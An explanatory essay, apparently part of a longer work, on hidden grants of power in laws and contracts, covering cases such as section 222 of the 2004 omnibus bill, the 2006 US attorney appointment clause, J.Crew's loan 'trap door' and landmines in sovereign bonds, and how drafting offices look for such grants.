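On Saturday, 20 November 2004, Congress took up a $388 billion spending package that combined nine annual funding bills. Section 222, a paragraph of about 60 words, gave the chairmen of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees access to the files of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The Senate's Congressional Record (2004), the official transcript of its debates, preserves the wording, nearly every phrase of which widened the chairmen's power.

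| Words in section 222 | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Notwithstanding any other provision of law governing the disclosure" of tax returns | Overrode the privacy rules that Congress had tightened after the Nixon administration searched tax returns for material on its enemies |
| "shall hereafter allow" | Left the head of the IRS no choice, and made the power permanent although the bill funded only one year |
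| "agents designated by such Chairman" | Let a chairman send anyone, not just committee staff |
| "any tax returns or return information" | Set no limit on whose returns the agents could see, or why |

Representative Robert Matsui compared section 222 with existing law in the House's Congressional Record (2004). The committees that write tax law could already obtain a person's return, but only in a closed session, and anyone who leaked it faced up to five years in prison. As Matsui read section 222, a staff member could ask for anyone's return and hand it to a newspaper without penalty.

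The paragraph got into the package because several tired people each assumed someone else would check it. Negotiators filed the package at 1 a.m. on the Saturday, and members received it at 6 a.m. Representative Steny Hoyer said three-quarters of it had never been before the full Senate. David Obey, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said staff had worked through several nights to finish. He had heard that two of them fainted while checking another part of the package, after more than two days without sleep.

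The IRS itself had drafted the wording, as its commissioner, Mark Everson, admitted to Senator Kent Conrad in a letter published as *Everson Explains IRS Role in Drafting Disclosure Provision in Omnibus Bill* (2004). House Appropriations staff had wanted to visit IRS processing centres on the same terms as staff of the tax-writing committees. IRS employees modelled their draft on the existing law for those committees, which lets a chairman designate "agents" to inspect returns. They copied the right of access but left out the protections that went with it. They had little time, and expected the House's own drafting office to perfect the text or someone else to vet it.

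Conrad, a Democrat from North Dakota, had his staff come in that Saturday to read the bill, which ran to 3,646 pages with its explanatory text. One person reading a page a minute would have needed about 61 hours, and the Senate was debating the package that evening. Conrad told each staff member to find and review the parts that matched their expertise. Steve Bailey, his tax counsel on the Senate Budget Committee, had worked on tax for more than 20 years and took the part that funded the Treasury. He saw immediately that section 222 was a serious problem.

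Dividing the work this way put the paragraph in front of someone who knew what the law normally required. A transport specialist reading it might have taken it for a rule about visiting buildings. But the method also depended on where the drafters put the paragraph. If it had been among the farm subsidies, a tax lawyer like Bailey would have had no reason to read it.

The Senate Finance Committee, which is responsible for tax law, also claimed the discovery. In a memo to reporters two days later, *Finance Committee Jurisdiction Over Tax Issues* (2004), the committee said that staff of its chairman, Chuck Grassley, had found the wording on their own on Saturday morning. It said they and their Democratic colleagues spent the day trying to get it removed but were rebuffed until more senators became involved. Each side had a reason to claim credit, since the memo was partly a defence of the committee's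 territory and Conrad's statement was partly a tribute to his employee. Both accounts could still be true, because two tax specialists could easily have spotted the same paragraph on the same day.

Two committee chairmen had even discussed the issue on the House floor earlier that day. Obey called the exchange relatively obscure and said he had yet to meet a member who had known the wording was in the bill.

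After Conrad raised it, the Senate unanimously rejected the paragraph. Congress then withheld the whole spending bill from the president until it could cancel section 222. Ernest Istook, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that oversees the IRS, told reporters there had been honest mistakes but no conspiracy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Honest Mistakes' or 'Beyond the Pale'?* He denied being behind the wording and said its purpose was to let staff visit processing centres, not to let them read individual returns.

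Not everyone believed this. A New York Times editorial that Conrad placed in the record asked why the text plainly mentioned tax returns if the aim was only oversight. Matsui doubted that any IRS employee had written it, because someone from the IRS would have started from the rules for the tax-writing committees. Nine days later, Everson answered both points in a letter, writing that the employees had started from those rules and that the mention of returns came from them. His explanation served his agency's interests, but it fits the wording better than a plot does. An AI drafter asked to give one committee the same access as another could make the same mistake, copying the sentence that grants access but missing the safeguards in the sections around it.

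### Prosecutors without confirmation

The United States has 93 US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Under a 1986 law, when a post fell vacant, the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, could appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days. After that, the local federal court chose the interim. The time limit gave the president a reason to send the Senate a nominee.

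In March 2006 Congress renewed the Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law it had passed after the September 2001 attacks. Section 502 of the renewal removed the 120-day limit and the court's role, and let an interim US attorney serve until a Senate-confirmed successor took over. If the president never nominated anyone, the interim appointee could stay indefinitely. Like the repeal in the Director bill, the change enlarged an existing power by removing a limit on it.

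The clause was added at the Justice Department's request in a conference committee, where members of both chambers merge their two versions of a bill into a text that neither chamber can then amend. According to the House debate in the Congressional Record's *Preserving United States Attorney Independence Act of 2007* (2007), the only official explanation was one sentence in the conference report, stating that the section "addresses an inconsistency in the appointment process of United States Attorneys". It did not describe the effect of the change. Representative Sheila Jackson-Lee said that the chief of staff to Arlen Specter, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, was responsible for inserting the clause without Specter's knowledge.

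Senators had months to read this text, unlike the 2004 spending package. The conference report came out in December 2005, and the Senate did not pass it until the following March. Most senators still missed the clause because they were arguing about surveillance, and nothing in the one-sentence explanation suggested checking the rules for appointing prosecutors.

Senators gave conflicting accounts of who noticed the clause first. In the Senate debate of 15 February 2007, printed as the Congressional Record's *Unanimous-Consent Request* (2007), the Democrat Patrick Leahy said that he had objected through his staff while negotiators were finishing the bill, "but to no avail". Minutes later his Democratic colleague Dianne Feinstein told the Senate that the clause had gone in "unbeknownst to any of us". Chuck Schumer later credited her with discovering it first. If Leahy was right, at least one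 office understood the change before the vote, but Feinstein, who sat on the same committee as Leahy, was not told.

Feinstein herself discovered the power through the government's use of it. Early in January 2007, she learned that the Justice Department had told at least seven US attorneys to resign and intended to replace them with people who would serve without Senate confirmation for the rest of George W. Bush's presidency. She thought senators would never have known if someone had not told her, because the prosecutors would have left quietly for other jobs.

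Justice Department officials had understood the clause much earlier. In September 2006 Kyle Sampson, the Attorney General's chief of staff, recommended to the White House that the administration use its new authority. He wrote that it could then give "far less deference to home-State Senators" and get its preferred people appointed faster. In another message he asked, "If we don't ever exercise it then what's the point of having it?" Sampson thought that if Congress found out, the worst outcome was repeal, which a single objecting senator could prevent, and that members of the House wouldn't care.

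An objection delayed the repeal in February, but on 20 March 2007 the Senate voted 94–2 to restore the 120-day limit and the court's role (Congressional Record, *Preserving United States Attorney Independence Act of 2007*, 2007). The House, which had already passed a similar bill, took up the Senate's version in May, and it became law in June.

The repeal did not fully protect the Senate's role. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, pointed out that the Attorney General could still make interim appointments, perhaps several in a row, and that a court's choice would not need confirmation either. His proposal to require the president to nominate someone within 120 days lost 56 to 40. In the House, Howard Berman, a Democrat, complained that the administration could still use a separate law on vacancies to extend an interim appointment by 210 days. It had done so nearly 30 times in five years.

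Specter denied that anyone had inserted the clause "in the dead of night" on his watch, according to Government Executive's *Senators weigh PATRIOT Act attorney provision*. He said he had only recently discovered it himself, and he supported changing the law back. His denial is compatible with his not having known about the clause if he meant that he had not hidden anything, but it is an awkward defence, since a chairman who did not know about the clause could hardly have explained it to anyone else.

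Ric Keller, a Republican who supported the repeal, described a better argument for the change itself. He said some members saw a conflict of interest when judges appointed the prosecutors who would appear before them. Kyl added that some courts had refused to make the appointments for that reason, and that a judge's appointment had once left South Dakota with two US attorneys at once. The Justice Department's representatives said that avoiding confirmation had never been their aim. Sampson's emails show that officials planned to use the clause that way, but the emails date from after it became law, so they don't prove why the department asked for it.

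### A right to sue, added at the last moment

In November 2025 Congress passed a funding bill to end a 43-day government shutdown. The bill required phone companies to tell Senate offices when investigators sought senators' data, and let senators sue the government if it obtained the data without this notice. The right to sue was retroactive, so eight Republican senators could claim over phone records that the special counsel Jack Smith had obtained while investigating attempts to overturn the 2020 election. The Washington Times (2025) put the damages at up to $500,000 per violation, and calculated that each senator could probably claim for two violations. Adams (2025), in *House Votes to Put Arctic Frost Lawsuit Provision on Ice*, quoted the wording as "$500,000 or the amount of actual damages", which sounds less like a maximum.

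The provision gave senators a claim for money but no authority to make rules or decisions for other people, so it is not a grant of power like the other cases here. It does show how leaders can get a provision enacted by adding it late.

Mediaite's *GOP Senators Slip Provision to Let Them Sue the Government* quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, put the provision in. Thune negotiated the final wording with Schumer, by then the Democratic leader, who said he had made sure it would also protect Democrats in future. The provision was in the part of the bill that funds Congress. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee for that part, said in the Senate's Congressional Record (2025) that it was not in the text his subcommittee reviewed and that nobody had negotiated it with them. Thune said in the same debate that the minority leader,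 the relevant committees and the Ethics Committee had all seen it. Evidently, at least some of the people responsible for that part of the bill had not. Senators could not use the Byrd rule, which lets them challenge provisions unrelated to the budget, because it covers only a special type of budget bill.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, said his staff found the provision shortly after the bill came out and he immediately alerted the press. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, admitted he did not know about it until the Senate had passed the bill. Many Republican senators said their leaders had blindsided them, according to NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators' Abilities to Sue*.

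The House could still have removed the provision at that point, but any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown, so it passed the bill unchanged. A week later, on 19 November, it voted 426–0 to repeal the provision. Inserting the provision late had worked even though people found the wording quickly and hardly anyone in the House was willing to defend it.

Thune would not put the House's repeal bill to a vote. When Heinrich tried to pass it without a vote, Lindsey Graham, one of the eight senators, objected. Thune instead offered a resolution that would send any damages to the Treasury. Heinrich refused, arguing that the Senate could not fix a statute with a resolution.

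The House then copied the Senate's method, voting 427–0 on 22 January 2026 to attach the repeal to spending bills that Congress had to pass by the end of the month, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). Graham held up the package until 30 January, when he relented in return for a promise of votes on two of his priorities, including a legal remedy for conservatives affected by the investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Senate passed the package 71–29 that day, according to Everett's *US Senate sends funding bill to House* (2026). The president signed the repeal on 3 February, 11 weeks after the first unanimous vote in the House. The signing date is the one on *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law* (2026), from Sen. Martin Heinrich's office.

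Thune maintained throughout that the provision was about "accountability and not profit", and that it protected senators of both parties from a politicised Justice Department. Graham argued that investigators had broken an existing law on Senate data and that the law offered no remedy. Even Wyden, who called the payments corrupt, agreed that senators should learn when the government obtains their records. The leaders could have made that case openly, in a separate bill. The dispute outlasted the provision. Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026) reports that Marsha Blackburn, another of the eight, sued Smith in September 2026, alleging that he had violated the Constitution by obtaining her records.

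### A British power in plain sight

The British government published its Legislative and Regulatory Reform Bill in January 2006. The first clause let ministers make orders "reforming legislation", which meant they could amend, repeal or replace almost any Act of Parliament. An order could not impose a tax or create a crime with a sentence of more than two years, and the minister had to consider the change proportionate and fair. But the bill did not confine the power to business regulation, which the government said was the bill's purpose.

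The clause was the bill's main provision, and ministers presented it as an improvement on a 2001 Act for cutting red tape that they had found too cumbersome. A reader who accepted that description could read the clause and still miss how much power it granted. A House of Commons committee warned about the bill's constitutional importance in early February, but the warning attracted little public attention.

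That changed in the middle of the month, when six law professors at Cambridge wrote to The Times. They listed things ministers could do by order under the bill, such as abolishing jury trial, putting people under house arrest and letting the prime minister dismiss judges. Opponents soon nicknamed it the Abolition of Parliament Bill. The professors had read the same text as everyone else, but they had asked what the worst minister could do with it and described the answer in terms a newspaper reader would understand.

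Jim Murphy, the minister in charge, replied that the government only wanted to reduce bureaucracy. He promised not to use orders for highly controversial measures, and said parliamentary committees could block any order. In May the government rewrote the bill. The version that became law in November lets ministers remove burdens and improve regulation, but rules out changes of constitutional significance and any amendment of the Human Rights Act.

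### The cases nobody found

| Case | Route into the text | Who found it | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 222 (2004) | Staff drafted it in haste for a huge spending package | Conrad's tax counsel and, by its own account, the Finance Committee's staff | Hours | Congress cancelled it before anyone could use it |
| Interim US attorneys (2006) | Negotiators added it in conference at the Justice Department's request | Leahy's staff, by his account, before the vote; Feinstein after the dismissals | About ten months from enactment to Feinstein's discovery | The government used it; Congress repealed it in 2007 |
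| Senators' phone records (2025) | Senate leaders added it to a bill to end a shutdown | Wyden's staff, by his account | Soon after the bill came out | Congress enacted it anyway and repealed it within 12 weeks |
| Legislative and Regulatory Reform Bill (2006) | The government published it as the first clause of its own bill | A Commons committee, then six law professors | About a month to the committee's warning, five weeks to the letter | The government narrowed it before enactment |

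These cases cannot show how often concealed grants occur or what share reviewers find, because the table cannot include grants that nobody found. But there is some direct evidence that people miss them. While Congress was investigating the dismissals of US attorneys, it learned of a second clause in the same Act, which had removed the rule that US attorneys must live in their districts. Berman said that someone had probably added it to make way for particular appointees. The clause came to light only because investigators were already looking at that part of the law.

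The cases people find are also unlikely to be typical. Section 222 threatened the privacy of every taxpayer, including every senator. The US attorney clause took a power away from the Senate, and the phone-records provision offered money to senators but not to members of the House. All three affected people who could object in Congress. If a clause let an agency change the mooring fees of a few hundred fishing boats, the owners might pay the new fee without learning where the power came from.

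Whether anyone notices a concealed power also depends on how its holder uses it. The Justice Department told seven prosecutors to resign on the same day in December 2006, which was bound to attract attention. If it had replaced one a year, each departure might have looked routine, and the clause might still be law.

One way to estimate what reviewers miss is to have two people search the same text independently and compare their lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If the first reader finds *a* hidden powers, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

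*N* = *ab* / *m*.

Suppose the first reader finds 12 hidden powers and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reader caught half of what the first one found, so their 10 are probably about half of the total, which gives an estimate of 20. Together they found 16 different powers, so about four remain. But the formula assumes that every power is equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone, the two lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The formula is also useless for very small numbers. If Conrad's staff and the Finance Committee's staff each found only section 222, it would give a total of one, wrongly suggesting that 3,646 pages written in a hurry contained no other hidden powers.

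Deliberate concealment is probably the most underrepresented among known cases, because the better someone hides a power, the less likely anyone is to find it. Someone who planned to hide a power would avoid a phrase as alarming as "any tax returns" and would choose a power whose victims had no allies in the legislature.

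## How did concealed grants get into contracts, and who found them?

Powers can be hidden in contracts, though it ought to be harder than hiding them in bills, because each side usually has a lawyer checking for anything that could hurt the client and either side can refuse to sign. The lawyers copy most of the text from earlier deals and concentrate on the price and the few terms still in dispute, and the people who sign often read only those terms. Choi, Scott and Gulati (2020), in *Revising Boilerplate*, noted that inefficient standard wording survives in many types of commercial contract, perhaps because the lawyers and bankers involved have short-sighted incentives.

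A concealed power is also harder to find and remove once it is in a signed contract than once it is in a law. Outsiders rarely see private contracts, so a rival political party's staff or a law professor is unlikely to notice it. Congress could repeal section 222, but a party to a contract needs the other side's agreement to change it, and will probably have to pay for that.

### A retyped release

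Deliberate concealment rarely leaves proof, but in one case the man responsible admitted it in an affidavit. John Hand, a lawyer, had worked for the American retailer Dayton-Hudson since 1967. The company dismissed him in February 1982 and offered him $38,000 to release it from any claims. Hand believed his employment contract already entitled him to the money. On 19 March, the day before the offer expired, he said he was ready to sign a release and brought one to a meeting.

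Hand had typed the release himself. According to *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, he used the same model of typewriter as the company, copied the headings, paragraphs and punctuation of its version, and attached the outline of his benefits in the same way. But in his version he gave up all claims "except as to claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". The company's representative signed it, and in December 1983 Hand sued the company on both grounds.

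In Hohfeld's terms, Dayton-Hudson thought it was buying an immunity from Hand's lawsuits, and those 11 words removed the part it needed most. After Hand sued, the company challenged the altered release. Hand said in his affidavit that he had acted "knowingly and deliberately" and wanted to "turn the tables" on the company. Courts normally hold people to contracts they sign without reading, but the Sixth Circuit made an exception because Hand's trick was the reason the company hadn't read this one. It upheld a ruling that restored the original wording, which ended his lawsuit. One of the three judges doubted that Michigan law allowed a court to bind Hand to the company's version, but agreed with the result because of Hand's conduct.

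Hand's silence about the changes made them fraudulent. If he had told the company's representative about the exception, the document would have been an ordinary counteroffer. A comparison text, which marks every change from an earlier draft, would also have exposed the exception immediately. But a comparison only helps when someone has changed the document, and in the next case the words were there from the first draft.

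### OpenAI's power over earned pay

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also asked departing employees to sign a release with a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They were not supposed to reveal that they had made this promise. If they refused to sign, they risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this public in Vox in May 2024.

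OpenAI's power to take back vested equity came from several documents. Employees received their equity as units in a holding company, whose terms let it cancel a departing employee's vested units unless the employee signed a release within 60 days. OpenAI wrote the release, so it could decide what people had to promise to keep pay they had already earned. It could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which they could turn their units into cash. An employee who read only the job offer would have seen equity that vested over time, and many employees were surprised to learn when they left that the company could take it back.

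Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published holding company documents with his signature, dated April 2023. Altman had an obvious reason to deny knowing, but executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read, so even people who hold a power may not know they have it.

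Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. If Altman's account is right, nobody lost vested equity. But the threat had led some people who might have spoken publicly about the company to sign away the right to do so.

### A 75-year lease approved in two days

In December 2008 Chicago leased its 36,000 parking meters to a private company for 75 years, in return for about $1.15 billion. The City Council approved the deal by 40 votes to 5, two days after Mayor Richard M. Daley announced it.

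Besides the income from the meters, the lease gave the company a financial claim on later decisions about the streets. The city could still close a road, remove a meter or change the parking hours, but beyond certain allowances it had to compensate the company for lost income. The lease also restricted the city's freedom to open cheap public car parks nearby that would compete with the meters. Hohfeld's distinction between having a power and being free to use it applies here. Chicago kept its powers over its streets, but until the 2080s it could owe the company money for adding a bus lane or holding a street festival.

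The city's inspector general, David Hoffman, examined the deal in June 2009. He estimated that the meters were worth about $2.1 billion to the city, nearly twice what it received. He also criticised the review, because council members had only days to consider the lease and no estimate of what the meters would earn if the city kept them. Daley's administration disputed the valuation. Under the compensation terms, the company soon billed the city tens of millions of dollars for street closures and for free parking by drivers with disability permits. Daley's successor, Rahm Emanuel, contested the bills and renegotiated parts of the deal in 2013.

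The contract's terms were not secret, and a council member with a month and a good lawyer could have found the ones on compensation. But the council had two days, which was not enough to work out what those terms might cost over 75 years.

### J.Crew's trap door

The lenders of J.Crew, an American clothing chain, were professional investors who had lent it about $1.5 billion, so haste is a poor explanation for what happened to them. Their security included J.Crew's trademarks, which gave them first claim on the company's name if it failed to repay them.

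J.Crew's 2014 loan agreement was 101 pages long. Section 7.02 prohibited J.Crew and its subsidiaries from making investments, including transfers of property to other companies in the group, and then listed the exceptions. Ayotte and Scully (2021), in *J. Crew, Nine West, and the Complexities of Financial Distress*, counted 21 exceptions, which together contained 32 cross-references and 44 defined terms. Three of the exceptions mattered here. Under the agreement, a "restricted" subsidiary had to follow the loan's rules, but an "unrestricted" one did not, and the lenders had no claim on the unrestricted subsidiary's property.

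| Exception | What it allowed | Basic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7.02(c) | Investments in restricted subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the loan | $150 million |
| 7.02(n) | Other investments of any kind | $100 million |
| 7.02(t) | Investments by one of those subsidiaries, if it financed them with the proceeds of an investment it had received | None of its own |

By 2016 J.Crew urgently needed to refinance about $500 million of other debt, but it had already pledged nearly everything it owned. Its advisers found a way to use the trademarks, which a valuer put at $347 million, as collateral again. J.Crew added the first two limits together and transferred 72% of the trademarks, worth $250 million, to a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. That subsidiary then relied on 7.02(t) to pass them to a new unrestricted subsidiary, which could pledge them to someone else.

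The second transfer depended on the word "proceeds", which most readers would take to mean money. *Collateral Controversy*, by the law firm Aird & Berlis, points out that the agreement used the word more than 100 times without defining it. J.Crew argued that the trademarks the Cayman subsidiary received as an investment were also the proceeds of that investment. Adding "cash" before "proceeds" would have blocked the argument. Ayotte and Scully think J.Crew originally negotiated 7.02(t) so it could invest in overseas businesses without a US tax charge, which would explain why the clause worried nobody.

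A valid transfer of property to an unrestricted subsidiary automatically released the lenders' claim on it. Under J.Crew's reading, the company could therefore weaken its lenders' legal position just by moving property between its own companies. This power came from the section meant to protect the lenders, where it appeared as the twentieth exception.

J.Crew's advisers saw the possibility before the lenders did, and the lenders' own agent, Bank of America, agreed to release the claim on the trademarks. *Eaton Vance Mgt. v Wilmington Sav. Fund Socy* (2018), a decision of the Supreme Court, New York County (a trial court), describes what followed. When lenders objected, J.Crew sued first, in February 2017, and asked for a ruling that the transfers complied with the agreement. In June it offered to repay part of the loan at full value and delete 7.02(t) if the lenders ratified the transfers.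 If a majority accepted, any lender who refused would get none of this repayment and lose the right to sue over the trademarks, which put strong pressure on lenders to agree. About 85% did, and J.Crew's case ended before any judge had decided what "proceeds" meant.

Some of the remaining lenders sued, but the courts dismissed their fraud claims. The 2019 appeal decision, *Eaton Vance Management v. Wilmington Savings Fund Society* (FindLaw), left them with only the claim that J.Crew had moved substantially all of their collateral, which would have required every lender's consent. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

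Other lenders responded by adding clauses known as J.Crew blockers to their agreements. But the law firm Orrick's *A "Trap Door" Intact* (2020) found that most of these blockers targeted the exact steps J.Crew had taken and left open other routes to an unrestricted subsidiary. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers*, from the credit research firm Octus, reports that blockers became more common than ever in 2025, though some investors may be checking only that a blocker is present, not what it does.

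### Landmines in government bonds

J.Crew's agreement might have been unusually careless. In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) looked for dangerous wording across the market for bonds that governments sell to international investors. They counted wording as a landmine if it departed from the standard form and someone had later used it as leverage in a repayment dispute. They collected 17 examples by following debt crises for a decade in countries such as Greece, Zambia and Sri Lanka. They then searched for these in 100 randomly chosen bonds from 2020 to 2022 and 75 from the early 1990s, and asked 31 leading lawyers how the wording had got there.

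Each of the 100 recent bonds contained at least one landmine, and the average was nine. Some landmines help activist investors obstruct a settlement that most creditors want. Others may let the issuing government change what it owes.

| Standard wording | Altered wording | What the government could claim | Share of bonds, 1990–95 | Share of bonds, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trustee for the investors may agree to correct a "manifest error" | The government may make the correction | A right to amend its own debt | 20% | 67% |
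| The government waives its immunity from lawsuits as far as the law where the creditor sues permits | The waiver applies as far as "applicable law" permits | A right to withdraw the waiver by passing a law | 31% | 39% |
| Payments are subject to tax and other laws "in the place of payment" | The bond omits those five words | A right to impose new costs on investors by law | 29% | 23% |

Only the first of these changes over time is statistically clear, but it is large, and the clause is the plainest grant of power in the study. A Zambian bond from 2012 let the government and its paying agent correct errors and make any other change that was "in the sole opinion of the Issuer, not materially prejudicial" to investors. Read literally, this would let Zambia cut the interest rate and declare that the cut did not materially harm investors. A court might not accept that, but investors would have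 to go to court to find out. Their case would be harder because, as *Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) explains, contract law presumes that sophisticated parties choose their words carefully, so a judge may treat a departure from the standard form as deliberate.

Scott and colleagues trace the problem to who takes part in the drafting. The government's lawyers propose most of the changes. They negotiate with a bank that will sell the bonds within days and wants to do so while market conditions are good. The government often chooses and pays the bank's lawyers. The investors who will hold the bonds for years have no lawyer of their own in the negotiation.

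The lawyers also differ in experience. A few work on defaults as well as new bonds and know which words will matter in a crisis, but most work only on new bonds and fill in the blanks of an earlier document. One senior lawyer told the researchers about pointing out an error to a young lawyer on the other side, who was "too petrified to change anything". Drafting was already fast long before modern AI. In a 2007 interview that Scott and colleagues quote, a partner described software that let junior lawyers produce one of these contracts in three and a half minutes.

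If this account is right, we should expect experts who represent governments to remove errors that hurt their clients and to leave, or sometimes add, wording that helps them. The figures mostly fit. For example, an overly broad clause that exposed governments to unnecessary claims fell from 31% of bonds to 3%, and seven of the eight landmines that favour governments became more common, though not all of those increases were statistically significant. Until 2014, the trustee of Ukraine's bonds had the power to judge whether a change would harm investors, but by 2018 the government had it. Russia had invaded in between, which made default more likely, but the bonds also had new underwriters with a different law firm, so the cause is uncertain.

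The evidence that anyone planted these terms on purpose is weaker. The lawyers resisted the suggestion, and one said the most he had seen was a government's lawyer who "won't fight hard to correct language that benefits his client". Governments represented by the busiest law firms had no more of the favourable landmines than other governments. Scott and colleagues suggest this is because most of the wording dates from earlier deals. They also counted mistakes that happened to help governments together with deliberate additions, so it's impossible to tell from the increase how much was planned.

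A dangerous clause can stay in new contracts for years after it becomes well known. In 2011, New York courts interpreted a routine promise to treat a bond equally with other debts as letting a few creditors stop Argentina from paying its other creditors. Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, found that meaningful revisions to the clause began only in late 2014, after borrowers had issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the old wording.

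### Did the experts accept the risk?

Some of the lawyers in the landmines study objected to the name "landmines" because they considered the terms sensible compromises. One recalled a government that doubted whether it could legally let New York law decide if its officials had authorised a loan. The two sides agreed that New York law would govern everything else, which was vague but allowed the sale to go ahead. Others said governments repay mainly to protect their reputations and usually settle amicably when they can't repay, so perfecting the wording isn't worth missing a good time to borrow.

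Economists have a more general version of this argument. *Price Discipline for Non-Price Loan Terms* (Badawi, Buccola and Nini, 2023) describes the standard model, in which a borrower decides how much flexibility to keep based on what investors will charge for it. Lenders who accept a power like J.Crew's would then receive a higher interest rate in return, and would have no more reason to complain when the borrower uses it than an insurer has when a customer makes a claim.

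Buccola and Nini (2024), in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, read more than 600 loan agreements from January 2016 to June 2022 to see whether lenders object to such powers. About half allowed unrestricted subsidiaries, and that share did not change after J.Crew. Lenders reacted much more strongly to a 2020 deal by the mattress maker Serta Simmons, in which a majority of lenders agreed to new debt that ranked ahead of the minority's loans. About 40% of earlier agreements would have blocked such a deal, mostly by accident, and within two years about 85% did. Buccola and Nini conclude that lenders can change their contracts quickly when they want to. Lenders seem to have kept unrestricted subsidiaries because these are useful, for example for financing a fast-growing business separately. They did start to protect trademarks and other intellectual property more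 often, but only in the second half of 2020, after several more companies had made transfers like J.Crew's.

This is good evidence that many lenders accepted the risk after J.Crew made it well known, but it doesn't show that J.Crew's own lenders understood the risk in 2014. Buccola and Nini themselves think many early contracts permitted such transfers inadvertently. The LSTA, the trade association for the US loan market, has warned that lenders may be surprised by what their agreements allow.

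Scott and colleagues tested more directly whether investors had priced in hidden terms. They looked at how bond prices responded to a series of Financial Times articles, co-written by one of them, on landmines in the bonds of countries in financial trouble. If investors had already known about the wording, the articles should have had no effect, but in every case the prices moved significantly. The results are preliminary, and bonds of countries near default are volatile anyway, but the findings suggest that investors had bought at least some of these bonds without knowing what the terms allowed.

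## How do drafting offices and legislative committees look for hidden powers?

Most legislatures employ specialist lawyers to write or check bills, and some also have a committee that looks for excessive powers. The drafters are well placed to notice a concealed grant, because they have to work out what a provision does in order to write it. But they work in confidence for whoever wants the bill, so they may be unable to warn the legislators who will vote on the bill. Committees can object publicly, but they see the bill later, and in Britain they start from an explanation written by the department that wants the power.

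### From instructions to a finished bill

In Britain, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel drafts the government's bills. A department's officials settle the policy, its lawyers write instructions for the drafters, and the office usually assigns at least two drafters to the bill. The office prefers instructions in ordinary prose to a ready-made draft, so that the drafters can check their wording against a separate account of what the bill is meant to do. The US House Office of the Legislative Counsel does similar work for members and committees, whose staff may explain an idea in a meeting or an email, or send their own draft. Its attorneys specialise by subject, so a bill on electricity networks would go to someone who already knows the relevant statutes.

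Suppose the safety agency behind the Director bill tells a drafter, "We need to regulate new kinds of business that start running networks." Before writing much, an experienced drafter would ask whether the agency wants to designate people who don't run a network, which laws a technical standard should override, and whether anyone can appeal. If the agency is only worried about companies that store electricity, the drafter can limit clause 2 to those companies, so that the Director gets no power over newspapers.

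An AI-written draft makes this conversation harder. The drafter receives finished wording, often with no explanation of its purpose, and can't tell whether the agency wanted an open-ended definition of "operator" or a chatbot added it.

The first draft usually raises more questions, and the text goes back and forth between drafter and client. A second drafter who took no part in those discussions reads the text more as an outsider would, and may notice that "operator" covers more people than the instructions do. Someone also has to check that the bill uses each defined term consistently and that every cross-reference leads to the right place. For the repeal in Schedule 5, this means opening the Utilities Act and reading section 12(3). Software can confirm that the section exists, but it takes someone who knows the instructions to see that the agency meant to repeal section 12(4).

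Both offices keep earlier drafts, which can show when a phrase first appeared. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the House office head's 2025 testimony to a subcommittee, describes a recent upgrade that put clients' emails and drafts in one system. If someone questioned the words "any other person whom the Director designates", an email filed with the draft that introduced them might explain them.

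None of this gives the drafter a veto. US law requires the House office to stay impartial on policy. If the client does want the power to designate anyone it likes, the drafter can warn against this and suggest something narrower, but must then write what the client wants. British drafters can take a constitutional concern to more senior government lawyers, but ministers decide. Good drafting therefore removes many accidental grants of power but may make deliberate ones more effective, because a professional will close gaps that a court could have used to limit them.

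A House bill can also skip legal review. Burke told the subcommittee that not all clients want one, and that the office had created its first "formatting only" track for people who bring their own text. This is a reasonable response to a growing workload, since it leaves attorneys more time for clients who want advice. But a member can submit a bill that a lobbyist wrote with a chatbot and get it back in the official layout without any House lawyer having considered what it does. Representative Luna's assurance that all House bill text comes from the Legislative Counsel is therefore no guarantee that a lawyer there has reviewed it.

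### What a comparison text would reveal

A comparison text can show how a bill would change existing law, as well as how it differs from an earlier draft. Under the House's Ramseyer rule, adopted in 1929, a committee that reports a bill amending or repealing a statute must include the affected text in its report, with deletions and insertions marked. Since 2022, House staff have also had software, the Comparative Print Suite, that can compare two versions of a bill on demand, or show how a bill would change current law and how an amendment would change the bill. To show the effect of a bill or amendment, the software has to parse instructions such as "strike 'may' and insert 'shall'" and apply them to the right sentence.

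For the Director bill, the two main kinds of comparison would show different things.

| Provision | Compared with existing law | Compared with the previous draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 2, the words on designation | New text with nothing to compare | Marked only if someone has just added them |
| Clause 41 | New text with nothing to compare | Marked only if someone has just added it |
| Schedule 3, paragraph 9 | No change to any of the Acts it overrides | Marked only if someone has just added it |
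| Schedule 5, the repeal | Section 12(3) printed in full with a line through it | Marked only if someone has just added it |

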